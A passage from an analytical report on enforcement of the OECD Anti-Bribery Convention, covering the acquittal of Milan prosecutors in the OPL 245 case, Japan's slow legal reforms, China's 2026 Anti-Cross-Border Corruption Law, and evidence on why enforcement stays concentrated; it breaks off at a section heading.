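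Prosecutors in Brescia then charged the Milan prosecutors Fabio De Pasquale and Sergio Spadaro with refusing to perform an official duty. The charge, which Giurisprudenza Penale (2024) published with part of the judgment, concerned material that another Milan prosecutor had collected in a related inquiry. In February 2021 he had allegedly emailed them information that cast doubt on Armanna's evidence and urged them to give it to the court and the defence.

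A Brescia court gave both men eight-month suspended sentences in 2024, and an appeal court upheld them in October 2025. On 18 June 2026 the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest court, annulled both judgments and fully acquitted the men, with no retrial.

In HEDA's *Italian Supreme Court Quashes Convictions of Prosecutors in OPL 245 Case* (2026), four campaign groups celebrated the decision. They maintain that the prosecutors never had the documents in question, which conflicts with the account in the charge. They also call the prosecution a politically motivated witch hunt. The acquittal does not establish a political motive, since the prosecution may simply have been mistaken.

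Prosecutors have a serious duty to disclose evidence that helps the defence, and British courts quashed three foreign bribery convictions because the Serious Fraud Office had neglected it. But the usual remedy is to correct the trial, and the defendants in Milan had already been acquitted. Five years of criminal proceedings against the two Milan prosecutors could discourage others from prosecuting a large company, even though both men were eventually cleared.

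### Why foreign bribery is hard to prove in Italy

The Working Group's complaints about Italy go well beyond this case. *Italy's Failure to Uphold Anti-Bribery Convention Exposed by OECD Report* (National Law Review, 2025), which promotes stronger whistleblower laws, quotes them at length.

One concerns "effective regret", a defence that lets an offender escape liability by identifying another perpetrator. In a domestic case, a company manager can name the official who took the money, and Italy can prosecute that official. If the official is foreign, Italy cannot prosecute, and the host state may not either, so the manager and the official may both go unpunished.

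Another defence is *concussione*, in which an official uses threats to extract a payment. Italian law treats the person who pays as a victim. The Working Group worries that courts accept this defence on little evidence, and that companies could use it to excuse ordinary bribes.

Italian courts also require proof that the payment broke the law of the official's own country, which the Working Group considers a clear breach of Article 1. The courts expect detailed proof of the corrupt agreement and tend to reject circumstantial evidence, although people who arrange bribes rarely write down the terms. Preliminary investigations have a six-month deadline, and some prosecutors have had to go to trial while still waiting for evidence from abroad. The limitation period is 15 years for individuals but only five for companies.

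Even a conviction in Italy may cost little. Under a planned increase, the maximum fines for companies would range from about €388,000 to €1.55 million, and mitigating factors could reduce them sharply. Italian courts cannot fine individuals for foreign bribery, though they can imprison them and confiscate money.

Two years after its 2022 review, Italy had fully implemented 18 recommendations, partly implemented 7 and not implemented 23. Enforcement had nearly stopped. Italy recorded 90 investigations between 2011 and 2022, or seven to eight a year, but only one new one in the two years after the review. It started no proceedings in those two years but obtained four convictions.

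The rules on evidence and defences alone cannot explain this fall, because most of them already applied when Italy was opening many more cases. The treatment of the Milan prosecutors is a plausible cause. HEDA and its partners also say that the Milan office's specialist anti-corruption unit, which the Working Group praised in 2022, has since become much weaker. But two years is a short period, and nobody has shown why prosecutors opened so few cases.

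### Interference or judicial correction

In June 2025 three of the campaign groups sent the Working Group a list of 60 instances in which they believed politics or Eni's nationality had compromised the case. According to HEDA, the Working Group promised to look into political interference once the proceedings against the prosecutors had ended. The Global Anticorruption Blog reports that the Working Group will consider Italy's compliance, including with Article 5, at its meeting of 8 to 11 December 2026.

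The Working Group's task is harder in Brazil and Italy than it was in its review of Britain's BAE decision, where the government had openly given its reasons for ending an investigation. In Brazil and Italy, judges made most of the important decisions, and the Working Group wants to protect judicial independence. Treating every acquittal or annulment as a breach would in effect ask courts to convict, but if the Group accepted every court decision without question, a government with friendly judges could escape Article 5 altogether.

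Reviewers cannot retry a case, but they can examine how it was decided. They can check whether a remedy is broader than the misconduct justifies, whether a full court has reviewed a single judge's order, and whether prosecutors can bring the case again. They can also compare how a powerful company and an ordinary defendant are treated. By these standards, annulling convictions after a finding of bias looks like legitimate correction, while Toffoli's general ban on the Odebrecht evidence looks much more doubtful. In Italy, the decision to drop the appeal deserves more attention than the acquittals, because a prosecutor made it and it left the higher courts nothing to decide on the criminal charges.

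Waiting for national courts to finish respects their independence, but it can make the review useless because limitation periods may expire and witnesses may become unavailable. The mission that Transparency International – Brazil proposed would have avoided part of this problem. Without taking a view on the merits, it would have pressed Brazil to have the full court hear the appeals promptly and to protect legal assistance and confiscated assets in the meantime. It would also have sought assurances against reprisals towards law enforcement staff and anti-corruption groups.

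## Japan and China: large exporters with few cases

Brazil and Italy brought large foreign bribery cases and later lost many of them. Japan has brought few cases, and completed five in its first twenty years under the Convention. China, the world's largest exporter, is not a party to the Convention and has almost no published cases, but in November 2026 it enacted its first law devoted to cross-border corruption.

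### Two ministries between the tip and the prosecutor

Japan's foreign bribery offence is in the Unfair Competition Prevention Act, a commercial statute that also protects trade secrets, while domestic bribery is in the Penal Code. This placement makes some sense, because the Convention also treats bribery as a distortion of competition. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) is responsible for the Act and publishes guidelines on what counts as foreign bribery, but its main job is to promote Japanese industry. In one case, the police asked METI whether the offence applied.

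According to the OECD's *Phase 4 Report on Japan* (2019), the Ministry of Justice had "clarified" at least ten allegations before prosecutors opened an investigation, something it had never done for any other offence. Five never led to an investigation. The Working Group thought the ministry's involvement might have contributed to delays of one to nine years. It found no case that either ministry had stopped for political reasons, but it worried that their roles could allow the influences Article 5 forbids.

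### What the reviews found

By June 2019 the Working Group knew of 46 allegations against Japanese companies and nationals. Japan had investigated 30 of them and convicted 12 individuals and two companies. By comparison, Germany had uncovered and investigated 121 cases in about six years.

Japanese government agencies had uncovered less than a fifth of the allegations themselves, and the Working Group had supplied half from its Matrix, which the OECD Secretariat compiles from public sources. Japanese embassies had instructions to watch the local press but had never reported a case on their own initiative. Two tips that third parties gave to embassies reached the Justice Ministry and the police only in February 2019, just after the reviewers' visit to Tokyo. Banks and other firms filed 417,465 reports of suspicious transactions in 2018, but no such report had ever led to a foreign bribery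 case.

Japanese prosecutors relied heavily on confessions and voluntary co-operation and did not routinely search for evidence. The police had taken part in only one foreign bribery investigation since 2011. Japan had 12 open investigations, nine of them based on allegations in the Matrix. It had opened those nine around the time of the review, although some of the allegations had been there for years, and had done nothing on them except ask other countries for evidence. The Working Group criticised Spain for the same habit three years later.

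Japan's limitation period was five years, so delay could end a case. In the Futaba case, a former executive of a car-parts maker had given a Chinese official cash and a handbag to avoid a customs penalty. The company escaped prosecution because the period had expired. Prosecutors could still charge the executive because a stay abroad had suspended the period for him, and he paid a fine of ¥500,000 (under $5,000).

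Japanese law also had a gap in jurisdiction. Japan could prosecute a company for a bribe paid abroad only if the person who paid was Japanese, or had conspired with a Japanese national or with someone in Japan. If a Brazilian sales manager in São Paulo bribed an official on his own initiative, Japan could not prosecute his Japanese employer.

American prosecutors punished some companies that Japan did not. The trading house Marubeni agreed to pay $54.6 million in 2012 and $88 million in 2014. A subsidiary of Olympus agreed to pay $22.8 million in 2016, and a subsidiary of Panasonic agreed to pay $137.4 million in 2018. By mid-2019 Japan had opened no proceedings against Marubeni, Olympus or Panasonic for bribery or false accounting.

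### How Japan resisted, then changed its law

The Working Group used many of its available measures on Japan. It ordered a repeat review in 2006, sent a technical mission in 2013 and a high-level mission in 2016, wrote to ministers three times between 2012 and 2016, and issued two public statements. In 2019 it made 51 recommendations and gave priority to four: a longer limitation period, higher fines for individuals, higher fines for companies, and jurisdiction over companies whose foreign employees pay bribes.

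METI set up a study group to consider whether the law needed to change. It reached no consensus for reform and found the four priority recommendations unfounded and irrelevant to Japan, according to the OECD's *Phase 4 Two-Year Follow-Up Report* (2021). The government accepted this conclusion. By October 2021 Japan had fully implemented seven recommendations, partly implemented 23 and left 21 unimplemented. The Working Group's chair had written to three ministers and the head of the public safety commission but had received no official reply. The Working Group decided to send another mission, issue another public statement and invite Japan's ambassador to explain.

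Japan then reversed its position and, according to Chambers' *Anti-Corruption 2026* (2026), amended the Act in 2023 in response to the Working Group's recommendations. The amendments took effect on 1 April 2024. Global Compliance News' *Japan amendments to legislation on bribery of foreign public officials* (2024) describes changes to penalties, corporate liability and the limitation period.

| Rule | Before April 2024 | Since April 2024 |
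|---|---|---|
| Maximum prison term | 5 years | 10 years |
| Maximum fine for an individual | ¥5 million | ¥30 million |
| Maximum fine for a company | ¥300 million | ¥1 billion |
| Limitation period | 5 years | 7 years |
| Bribe paid abroad by a Japanese company's foreign employee | Covered only with a Japanese link | Covered |

Peer review probably deserves more credit here than for Spain's whistleblower law or Germany's bill on corporate fines, since Japan had no European directive to implement. But it took a very long time. The Working Group had known about the jurisdiction gap since at least 2006, when it learned that Japan had dropped investigations mainly because of it.

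The new maximum fine of ¥1 billion is still low for a large company. It was worth about $6.6 million when the amendments took effect, roughly a twentieth of what Panasonic's subsidiary agreed to pay in the United States. The Working Group had suggested either raising the maximum or linking fines to the bribe or the profit, and Japan raised the maximum. Courts can also confiscate the proceeds of foreign bribery, but they have only had that power since 2017.

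The amendments do not apply to earlier conduct, so they do not cover the suspected bribery by Toyota's Thai subsidiary that American prosecutors stopped investigating in 2025. Cases under the new rules may not reach court until late in the decade, and they will depend on better detection, which the amendments do little to improve. Japan has set up a unit to check suspicious transaction reports for signs of foreign bribery, and in 2020 it extended whistleblower protection to company directors and officers.

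### The Mitsubishi Hitachi case

Mitsubishi Hitachi Power Systems was building a power plant in Thailand in 2015 when a senior transport official demanded money to let its cargo through. Its managers paid 11 million baht (about $357,000). A whistleblower alerted the company, which investigated and reported itself to Tokyo prosecutors.

In June 2018 Japan introduced an "agreement procedure", under which prosecutors can drop or reduce charges in return for evidence against someone else. A month later, Mitsubishi Hitachi became the first to use it. The company handed over documents from Thailand and made its staff available as witnesses. Prosecutors agreed not to charge the company, and it paid no penalty. They produced the agreement in court, but Japan refused to show it to the Working Group's reviewers, citing confidentiality.

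Two of the managers pleaded guilty, and in March 2019 the Tokyo District Court gave them suspended prison terms of 18 and 16 months (The Japan Times, *Ex-Mitsubishi Hitachi Power Systems execs convicted*, 2019). Their superior, Satoshi Uchida, denied approving the bribe but received a suspended term of 18 months that September. In July 2020 the Tokyo High Court replaced this with a ¥2.5 million fine. It did not believe the subordinates' testimony that Uchida had approved the bribe, and found that he had repeatedly urged them to look for alternatives (The Japan Times, *Japan's first plea deal Tokyo High Court nixes suspended term given ex-exec*, 2020). Uchida and the prosecutors appealed (Sekiguchi, *Japan MHPS Thai bribery case appealed to Supreme Court*, 2020), and the Supreme Court restored the suspended sentence in May 2022.

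The deal led to convictions that prosecutors might not otherwise have won. But the company whose project the bribe was meant to help paid nothing, unlike most companies that settle in the United States or Britain. Thai investigators were still building a case against the recipients when Uchida was first sentenced, according to the Bangkok Post's *Japanese exec sentenced for bribing Thai official*.

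### China's offence of 2011

China made foreign bribery a crime in May 2011 by adding a paragraph to Article 164 of its Criminal Law. The offence is giving property to a foreign official, or an official of an international public organisation, to obtain an improper commercial benefit. Individuals face up to ten years in prison. Companies can be fined, and the managers responsible can go to prison.

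The wording is narrower than the Convention's. It refers to giving property, while the Convention also covers offers, promises and advantages that are not property, such as a job for an official's child. Because the benefit must be "improper", a company could also argue in its defence that it was the best-qualified bidder, which the Convention does not allow.

Published convictions under the provision are very rare. Transparency International gave China a score of zero for 2018 to 2021, which means its researchers found no investigations.

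China prefers the United Nations Convention against Corruption, which it ratified in 2006. Like the OECD convention, the UN treaty requires states to outlaw foreign bribery, but it also covers bribe-takers, stolen assets and fugitives, which have been China's priorities. China brought back 14,048 fugitives from abroad between 2015 and 2024, according to Xinhua's *China's draft law calls for fair, equitable global anti-corruption governance system* (2026).

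### The Anti-Cross-Border Corruption Law

The legislature published a draft law on 28 August 2026 and passed a revised version on 6 November, after two readings. The National People's Congress Standing Committee's *中华人民共和国反跨境腐败法* (2026), the enacted text, took effect the same day. It defines cross-border corruption as five kinds of conduct:

- **Bribery of foreign officials** by Chinese citizens, by Chinese companies and their subsidiaries, or by foreigners while in China.
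- **Bribery of Chinese officials**, their associates or state bodies by foreign people and companies, and the taking of those bribes.
- **Other corruption by Chinese citizens and companies abroad**, including embezzlement and wasting state assets.
- **Similar conduct wholly or partly abroad** that has effects in China.
- **Flight and hidden assets**, meaning suspects who escape abroad and corrupt money that crosses borders.

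Only the first of these overlaps with the OECD Convention. The law creates a national mechanism led by the National Supervisory Commission, the state anti-corruption body, with foreign affairs, police, finance, commerce and other departments taking part.

The August draft, the National People's Congress Standing Committee's *中华人民共和国反跨境腐败法(草案)*, sets detailed duties for Chinese companies with branches, subsidiaries or investments abroad, and for the Chinese branches and subsidiaries of foreign companies. They must assess their risks, check agents and other third parties, keep accurate accounts and train staff. State-owned companies must also supervise key overseas posts and projects, for example by sending out their own finance chiefs and rotating staff. *以法治思维和法治方式开展跨境腐败治理* (Li, 2026), a report of an official briefing on the enacted law, confirms that the law makes such compliance programmes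 a legal duty for the first time. China has more than 50,000 companies abroad.

Under China's draft law, a company that finds suspected cross-border corruption must report it to the supervisory authorities or the police. Morrison Foerster's *China's Draft Anti-Cross-Border Corruption Law* (2026) notes that the draft does not specify how much evidence triggers the duty or how soon the company must report. It is also unclear whether a compulsory report qualifies for the lighter penalties that the draft offers for coming forward. If it does not, a company has less reason to look hard for bribery by its own staff.

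Arnold & Porter's *China Issues Draft Anti-Cross-Border Corruption Law* (2026) notes that the draft adds no new crimes. The draft leaves punishment for bribery to existing laws, and its new penalties are for poor compliance. A company that ignores an order to correct its failings may have to suspend business or may lose its licence.

### Keeping foreign investigators out

The draft also bars foreign authorities, organisations and individuals from carrying out anti-corruption enforcement in China without official approval, and bars anyone in China from giving them evidence or other help with it. If a Chinese company listed in New York discovered that its subsidiary had bribed an African minister, it would have to tell the Chinese authorities, but it would need their permission before sending emails from its Shanghai office to American prosecutors.

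Chinese statutes on criminal assistance, securities and data already imposed similar limits, and Morrison Foerster does not think the draft goes further. The firm expects genuine internal investigations to remain lawful, though no court has tested this. France's blocking law works similarly, but French prosecutors have used their position to run joint cases with other countries. It is much less certain that Chinese authorities will do the same.

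The enacted law also lets China retaliate against states that use anti-corruption as a pretext to contain China, or that improperly apply their own laws to Chinese companies abroad. Before the draft appeared, some experts expected the law to shield companies from foreign "long-arm jurisdiction", according to The Korea Times' *China eyes cross-border corruption law* (2026). But the law also covers some conduct by foreigners abroad that has effects in China.

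### The law beside the Convention

| Subject | OECD Convention | China's 2026 law or August draft |
|---|---|---|
| Overseas subsidiaries | No express duty to cover them | Covered |
| Compliance programmes | Encouraged by a recommendation | Compulsory |
| Reporting by companies | No duty | Compulsory |
| Choice of cases | No regard to economic interest or foreign relations | Communist Party leadership; protection of national interests |
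| Evidence for other states | Prompt help between parties | Under treaties or reciprocity; refusal possible if China is handling or has closed the case |
| Outside review | Compulsory and public | None |

China therefore requires more of companies than the Convention does, but much less of the state. The gap is widest on Article 5. A Chinese investigator who chose not to pursue a state-owned builder, in order to protect a strategic port project, could argue that this served the country's "development interests", one of the law's stated purposes.

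Peer review would make that problem easier to see but would not remove it. China says it investigated 505 cross-border corruption cases in 2025, but that figure does not show how many involved bribes to foreign officials. Reviewers would ask how many did, compare the answer with allegations in the foreign press and publish it. Under the UN convention's own reviews, a government can keep the full report private and refuse a visit. The OECD procedure is stricter, but Japan's record suggests some caution about what it could achieve. Japan is an open democracy and still withheld information about its investigations for years.

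### Other explanations for the low numbers

Japan may have few cases because its companies bribe less often than others, rather than because its government is unwilling to act. The small number of allegations is consistent with less bribery. The American penalties show that some large Japanese companies did bribe, but not how often. There is even less evidence about China, because journalists and whistleblowers there have less freedom to expose a company.

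Concealment only partly explains why Japan has so few cases. Many bribes may well be hidden, but Japan had not formally investigated 16 of the 46 known allegations, and half of the 46 came from public sources.

Some punishment also comes through means other than a foreign bribery charge. Japan's development agency, for instance, barred a railway consultancy from aid contracts for three years after it paid $1.6 million in bribes in Vietnam, Indonesia and Uzbekistan. But Japan did not consider charges such as false accounting or money laundering in five cases that it judged too old or too weak for a bribery charge. In China, a manager who pays bribes abroad with state money might face party discipline or an embezzlement charge, and the case would not appear as foreign bribery. This could be common, but nobody outside the government can check without published case data.

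Japan's weak law was a real obstacle. Prosecutors had only five years to bring a case and no jurisdiction over foreign employees, so they could have lost cases through no fault of their own. But the government knew about these defects and declined to fix them as late as 2021, so until then the weak law is better seen as part of Japan's unwillingness to enforce the Convention than as a separate explanation for its few cases. The obstacle has been much smaller since April 2024, so the number of new investigations will be a fairer test of how far Japan wants to enforce the Convention.

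## Why enforcement has stayed concentrated

Five explanations for the concentration of enforcement are worth testing against the national records: the incentives of exporting states, American pressure, legal tools, detection, and the independence and resources of prosecutors. Legal tools and resources are hard to treat as separate causes, because a government that does not want prosecutions can choose weak laws, short deadlines and small budgets. Japan's few cases, for example, can't easily be attributed to its weak law alone, because that law was partly a choice.

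### What a state gains by not enforcing

A state that prosecutes its own exporter pays for the investigation and may lose contracts and tax revenue, while most of the benefit goes to the host state and rival bidders. *The Domestic and International Enforcement of the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention* (Brewster, 2014) adds that a state cannot keep the gains from cleaner markets for itself. If officials in a host state stop taking bribes, exporters from every country benefit, including those whose governments never prosecuted anyone. Under a trade agreement, a state can respond to a violation by raising tariffs. The Convention's parties have no equivalent remedy because they cannot exclude a lax state from the benefits.

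In an invented example, one company from state A and one from state B compete for contracts worth €100 million in a third country. If both bribe or neither does, they share the contracts equally. If only one bribes, it gets €80 million and the other €20 million. Bribing costs a company €20 million. Policing one state's companies costs €5 million and stops them from bribing. The table shows what each state ends up with, in millions of euros, with A's result first.

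| Policy of state A | State B enforces | State B does not enforce |
|---|---|---|
| Does not enforce | 60, 15 | 30, 30 |
| Punishes only its own companies | 45, 45 | 15, 60 |
| Punishes both states' companies | 40, 45 | 40, 50 |
| Punishes only B's companies | 55, 15 | 55, 20 |

The first two rows show a prisoner's dilemma. Both states do better if both enforce than if neither does, but each gains €15 million by not enforcing, whatever the other does.

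In the last two rows, A can also punish B's companies. An expected fine of just over €10 million deters them, because a company gains only €10 million by bribing. If B does nothing, A gets €40 million by policing everyone, compared with €30 million if nobody enforces. B no longer profits from bribery, but it still does slightly better by leaving enforcement to A. Foreign prosecutors can therefore deter B's companies without B bringing a case. B has a stronger reason to act if some of its companies bribe anyway and A keeps the fines, as the United States did with French companies before 2016.

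American history fits the model fairly well. While the United States was the only country with such a law, it rarely used it. According to Brewster, the Justice Department brought fewer than three prosecutions a year before 1998 and more than twelve a year afterwards. In a later article, Brewster (2020) argues that the Convention made this growth possible because it gave American prosecutors a legitimate basis for pursuing foreign companies. They could then enforce the law without putting American exporters at a disadvantage.

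The bottom row shows how A could be tempted to use this power selectively. If B does not enforce, A does best by punishing B's companies and sparing its own. *The Political Economy of Anti-Bribery Enforcement* (Cohen and Li, 2024) found some evidence of such a bias. The probability of an FCPA action against a foreign company rose by over 21 per cent before US Senate elections, with no comparable rise for American companies, and the pre-election cases tended to be weaker.

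The model does not easily explain why Munich prosecutors began investigating Siemens, one of Germany's largest exporters, before the Americans did. One reason may be that a state is not a single decision-maker. A local prosecutor does not bear the loss of contracts that an economics ministry worries about.

### Whether American cases led other states to act

Kaczmarek and Newman (2011), in *The Long Arm of the Law*, tested whether American cases against a country's companies led that country to enforce its own law. They compiled data for 1998 to 2008 on the OECD countries that originally signed the Convention. They estimated that, other things being equal, the odds of a country bringing its first foreign bribery case were about 21 times higher once the United States had acted against a defendant from that country.

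They suggested three ways this could happen. An American case could warn other companies in the country, help its prosecutors obtain money and political support, or embarrass the government enough to help the opposition. Their data end just as American penalties became large. According to *Pattern or Paranoia* (2026), the $800 million that Siemens paid in the United States in December 2008 was more than fifteen times the next-largest FCPA settlement.

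Acorn and Allen (2021), in *Transnational Legal Spillover?*, repeated the test for 29 countries with data to 2018. They used the OECD's official records instead of the Transparency International reports used in the earlier study. They also counted every year in which a country completed at least one case, rather than only its first. Under this rule, Hungary's two dozen actions from a single investigation count as one active year. Finland has six active years, even though some of its cases ended in acquittal.

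| Test | Likelihood of enforcement after American action |
|---|---|
| Kaczmarek and Newman, first case | 21 times higher |
| Acorn and Allen, first case | 4.5 times higher |
| First case, in a model that includes later cases | 2.9 times higher |
| Later cases, in the same model | 1.8 times higher, but not statistically significant |
| First case, adjusted for exposure to corruption | 1.6 times higher, but not statistically significant |
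| Later cases, adjusted for exposure to corruption | 1.2 times higher, but not statistically significant |

The last adjustment, for exports to corrupt markets, matters most. A country that exports heavily to these markets probably has more bribery to find, which would attract both American prosecutors and its own. Acorn and Allen therefore measured each country's yearly exports to states with poor corruption scores. A country with 2.7 times the exports to such states was about 1.7 times as likely to enforce, and after this adjustment the American cases no longer predicted much about enforcement. The published version, Acorn and Allen (2024), likewise finds no evidence of a sustained increase in enforcement.

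This is a good reason to discard the figure of 21, but American pressure may still have had an effect. The adjusted estimate for a first case is compatible with anything from a halving of the rate to a more than fourfold increase. The exposure measure partly reflects the size of a country's exports, and a count of active years misses changes like the one in France, where American penalties helped produce a new law and much larger cases.

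Japan is the clearest case against the theory that American penalties pressure home governments into enforcing their own laws. By mid-2019, it had not followed the American penalties on its companies with proceedings of its own. An American fine gives a government more reason to act, but the government can still choose not to.

### Laws, settlements and time limits

Legal tools partly explain why enforcement against companies has differed from enforcement against individuals. German law lets prosecutors choose whether to fine companies, and Germany punished hundreds of people but few companies under it. France brought large corporate cases only after it created a settlement procedure. The OECD's *Foreign Bribery Report* (2014), which analysed 427 cases from 17 countries, found that 69 per cent had ended in settlements. *Policeman for the World*, by Christensen, Maffett and Rauter, stresses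 the role of the FCPA's accounting rules in the growth of US cases against foreign companies in the mid-2000s. Prosecutors can use those rules without proving the bribe itself.

Time limits matter because foreign bribery cases are slow. According to the OECD's 2014 report, the average time between the last criminal act and the sanction rose from about two years in 2003 to 7.3 years in 2013. Part of this rise was inevitable, since most parties' laws were too new in 2003 for any case under them to have lasted ten years. But 46 per cent of all the cases took between five and ten years. A five-year limit, which Japan had until 2024 and which Spain and Italy apply to companies, would have ended many of them unless it was suspended. The figures probably understate the problem because they leave out cases that ran out of time.

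Better laws have not reliably led to more cases. Britain has had one of the strictest foreign bribery offences since 2011 but still completes only a modest number of cases. In Italy, new investigations nearly stopped even though the rules had changed little.

### How cases come to light

Neither the briber nor the official has a reason to report a bribe, and the people it harms rarely know about it. The 2014 report traced how its 427 cases reached the authorities, and the OECD's *The Detection of Foreign Bribery* (2017) did the same for 263 schemes that authorities had dealt with by June 2017.

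| How authorities learned of the bribery | 427 cases, to 2014 | 263 schemes, to 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| The company or individual reported it | 31% | 22% |
| Police, customs or similar agencies | 13% | 2% |
| Legal assistance between countries | 13% | 7% |
| Media | 5% | 2% |
| Whistleblowers who went to the authorities | 2% | 2% |
| Other sources | 7% | 10% |
| Unknown | 29% | 55% |

The two columns are not directly comparable because one scheme can produce several cases and the second study has many more unknown sources. Among cases with a known source, self-reports made up 44 per cent in the first study and about half in the second. Agencies that might be expected to notice foreign bribery almost never did. In the first study, suspicious transaction reports led to six cases, while a tax office and an embassy produced one each.

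Companies that reported themselves had mostly found the bribery through internal audits (31 per cent) or while examining a business they were buying (28 per cent). Whistleblowers had alerted another 17 per cent, so the 2 per cent in the table understates their role. In a later sample of 65 concluded cases, the OECD found that self-reports led to sanctions more often than media reports or whistleblowers did, perhaps because the company had already collected the evidence.

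These studies mostly describe how American cases begin. By mid-2014 the United States had punished people or companies for 128 separate schemes, Germany for 26 and South Korea for 11. No other country had reached ten. As of 2017, only six parties had concluded foreign bribery settlements based on self-reports: Brazil, the Netherlands, Norway, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States. France, Germany, Italy and Spain could also settle cases, but had no policy of rewarding companies that came forward.

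Self-reporting, the most productive source of cases, therefore depends on existing enforcement, because companies have little reason to confess unless they fear discovery. Even then, a company may stay silent if a confession in one country could lead to charges in another. Joint settlements reduce this risk, according to *The Rise of Global FCPA Settlements*. A state that rarely enforces its law receives few confessions, which helps keep its enforcement low.

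Difficulty detecting bribery explains less about what happens once an allegation is known. At the end of 2016, 29 parties had more than 500 investigations under way between them, but only 19 had ever imposed a criminal sanction. Spain had dozens of investigations but few indictments, and Japan had not investigated about a third of the known allegations. In these countries, cases failed mainly after the authorities had learned of them.

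### Independence and staff

Political control over prosecutors fits the BAE case and the American order of 2025. Italy's experience points to a different threat, because prosecutors there became defendants. According to the Global Anticorruption Blog, Danielle Goudriaan, a former chair of the Working Group, argued in January 2026 that prosecutors must be able to make good-faith decisions on circumstantial evidence without facing personal criminal liability.

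But prosecutors' independence cannot explain why the United States led for so long. Its federal prosecutors answer to an attorney general appointed by the president, yet they were the most active in the world for two decades. Political leaders let them work and paid for specialists, and when the leadership changed its mind, enforcement fell within months. Independence seems to matter mainly for protecting a programme that already exists.

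Money and staff matter in cases that take seven years and need evidence from several countries. Withholding them is also the easiest way for a government to limit enforcement without telling anyone to drop a case, so a small budget may be as much a sign that the government is unwilling to prosecute as a cause of inaction.

### What peer review changes

The legal scholar Daniel Tarullo gave reasons for pessimism about the Convention in 2004. According to Brewster's 2014 article, he described the negotiations as a prisoner's dilemma in which every state wanted to protect its exporters. One politician he quoted said that his country's companies needed to bribe to compete with more efficient American ones. Governments still have this interest after they ratify a treaty. If they review one another, each has a reason to be lenient in the hope that the others will be lenient in return.

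Brewster argues that the duty to enforce is also too vague. The Convention does not specify how many prosecutors a state must employ or how hard they must look for bribery, so other governments struggle to prove a breach or decide on a proportionate response. She preferred that the United States continue its vigorous enforcement, but that option is no longer available in the same form.

The reviews of Spain, Britain and Japan were nevertheless strict, partly because of who conducts them. *Peer review and compliance with international anti-corruption norms* (Jongen, 2021) draws on a 2015 survey of 74 Working Group participants and interviews with 17. About half of the delegates Jongen contacted worked for justice ministries or prosecution services. The delegates met every three months, developed close ties and shared similar views about foreign bribery. Many had a professional interest in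 enforcement, even though their governments may have shared an interest in laxity.

Jongen found that 76 per cent of respondents thought the Group exerted peer pressure to a large extent or completely, and 90 per cent of delegates felt under pressure to carry out its recommendations. That pressure often did not reach the rest of their governments. Colleagues in finance ministries felt less bound by what delegates had agreed in Paris, and one delegate who told the government about a negative report said it "hardly caused a stir". Jongen concludes that peer review needs political will to produce compliance. Her study records the views of participants, of whom 38.5 per cent replied, so it cannot establish what effect the reviews had.

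Peer review has had a much more visible effect on legislation than on enforcement. Every party has passed implementing legislation, as Denler (2023) notes in *The OECD Anti-Bribery Convention's Necessary Dual Commitments*. Japan's 2023 amendments and Britain's corporate offence both owe a good deal to the Working Group. A new statute has little effect on exporters until someone applies it, so governments can give way on legislation more easily than on prosecutions.

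There is little evidence that the reviews lead to more prosecutions. Acorn and Allen included the reviews in their model and found no reliable link with enforcement. The estimated effect of Phase 3, the first round to concentrate on enforcement, was close to zero. The test is weak because all the countries went through the same phases within a few years of one another, which makes the effect of a review hard to separate from other changes over time. Examples of the Group changing the course of a case are rare, though Mark Pieth credits it with making Sweden reverse a politically motivated decision to drop one.

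The Global Anticorruption Blog's *Expansion of the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention* is more favourable. It calls the treaty far more effective than its supporters had predicted and reports that many well-informed people give most of the credit to peer review, though it notes that the effect is hard to measure. Davis explains in *The Limits of Evidence-Based Anti-Bribery Law* why data may never settle such disputes. Bribery and enforcement are both difficult to measure, causes are hard to isolate, and a reform that works in one country may not work in another. He argues that judgement may be a better guide than research under these conditions. On that basis, the most defensible view is that peer review greatly improved the laws and had a modest effect on prosecutions, mostly where a scandal or a sympathetic government had already created an opening.

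### Comparing the national records

| Country | Record | Explanation it supports | Explanation it weakens |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Most active until 2025 | Incentives, resources | Independence |
| Germany | Investigated Siemens first; punishes few companies | Legal tools | Incentives |
| France | Became active against companies after 2016 | American pressure, legal tools | Incentives |
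| United Kingdom | Dropped the BAE case, later settled large ones | Incentives, then legal tools | Detection |
| Japan | Few cases despite American penalties | Incentives | American pressure |
| Spain | Many investigations, few results | Legal tools, resources | Detection |
| Italy | New investigations nearly stopped after 2022 | Independence | Legal tools |
| Brazil | Punished companies, then lost much of the evidence | Independence | Detection |

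The explanation based on legal tools fits the most countries in the table, but governments choose their own laws, so weak tools may reflect a reluctance to prosecute. Nearly every exporting state has an incentive to spare its companies, which explains why enforcement is usually low but cannot by itself explain why France and Japan diverged. The other explanations account better for the exceptions. In France, Germany and Britain, a scandal or a large foreign penalty made inaction embarrassing or expensive. Those countries also had prosecutors who could use the opportunity, and France and Britain gave them better laws. Japan also had the foreign penalties, but it lacked willing prosecutors.

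The United States has combined well-staffed prosecutors with the power to punish other countries' companies. No other party has had both on a similar scale, which is probably the main reason enforcement has stayed concentrated.

### What the American retreat could reveal

The 2025 pause removed part of the pressure on other states, for reasons unrelated to their own enforcement. Self-reports and new investigations in France, Britain, Switzerland and Germany should decline over the next few years if that pressure kept those countries active, and hold steady or rise if they now enforce for domestic reasons. Drago Kos, another former chair of the Working Group, said in January 2026 that France, Britain and Switzerland were already increasing their efforts, but completed cases do not yet show it.

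Sanctions lag too far behind events to settle the question soon. New investigations and self-reports respond faster, though few governments publish them consistently.

Comparing companies would be more informative than comparing national totals. Crippa argues that US authorities are more likely to prosecute foreign companies that have invested in the United States, because those companies care more about their reputation there and are more willing to co-operate. The US retreat should therefore affect these companies most. If they stop reporting bribery to their home states while companies without US investments behave as before, much of what looked like national enforcement probably depended on fear of US prosecution.

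## Whether the Convention has reduced bribery

Prosecutions are meant to reduce bribery, but the number of prosecutions is a poor guide to how much companies bribe. Suppose companies from one country pay 100 bribes in a year and prosecutors detect 5 per cent of them, which produces five cases. If bribery later falls by 40 per cent, to 60 bribes, but prosecutors detect 15 per cent of them, the number of cases rises to nine.

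Surveys can understate bribery because managers have good reason to hide it. The Convention gives managers from party states another reason, since an admission could lead to prosecution at home. Jensen and Malesky (2017), in *Nonstate Actors and Compliance with International Agreements*, found signs of this among foreign companies in Vietnam. After the Working Group began its Phase 3 reviews, which concentrated on enforcement, the share of companies from party states that skipped a direct question about unofficial payments rose from about 26 to 33 per cent. If the companies that stopped answering were the ones that bribed, reported bribery would fall even if companies paid as many bribes as before.

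### A question that protects the person answering

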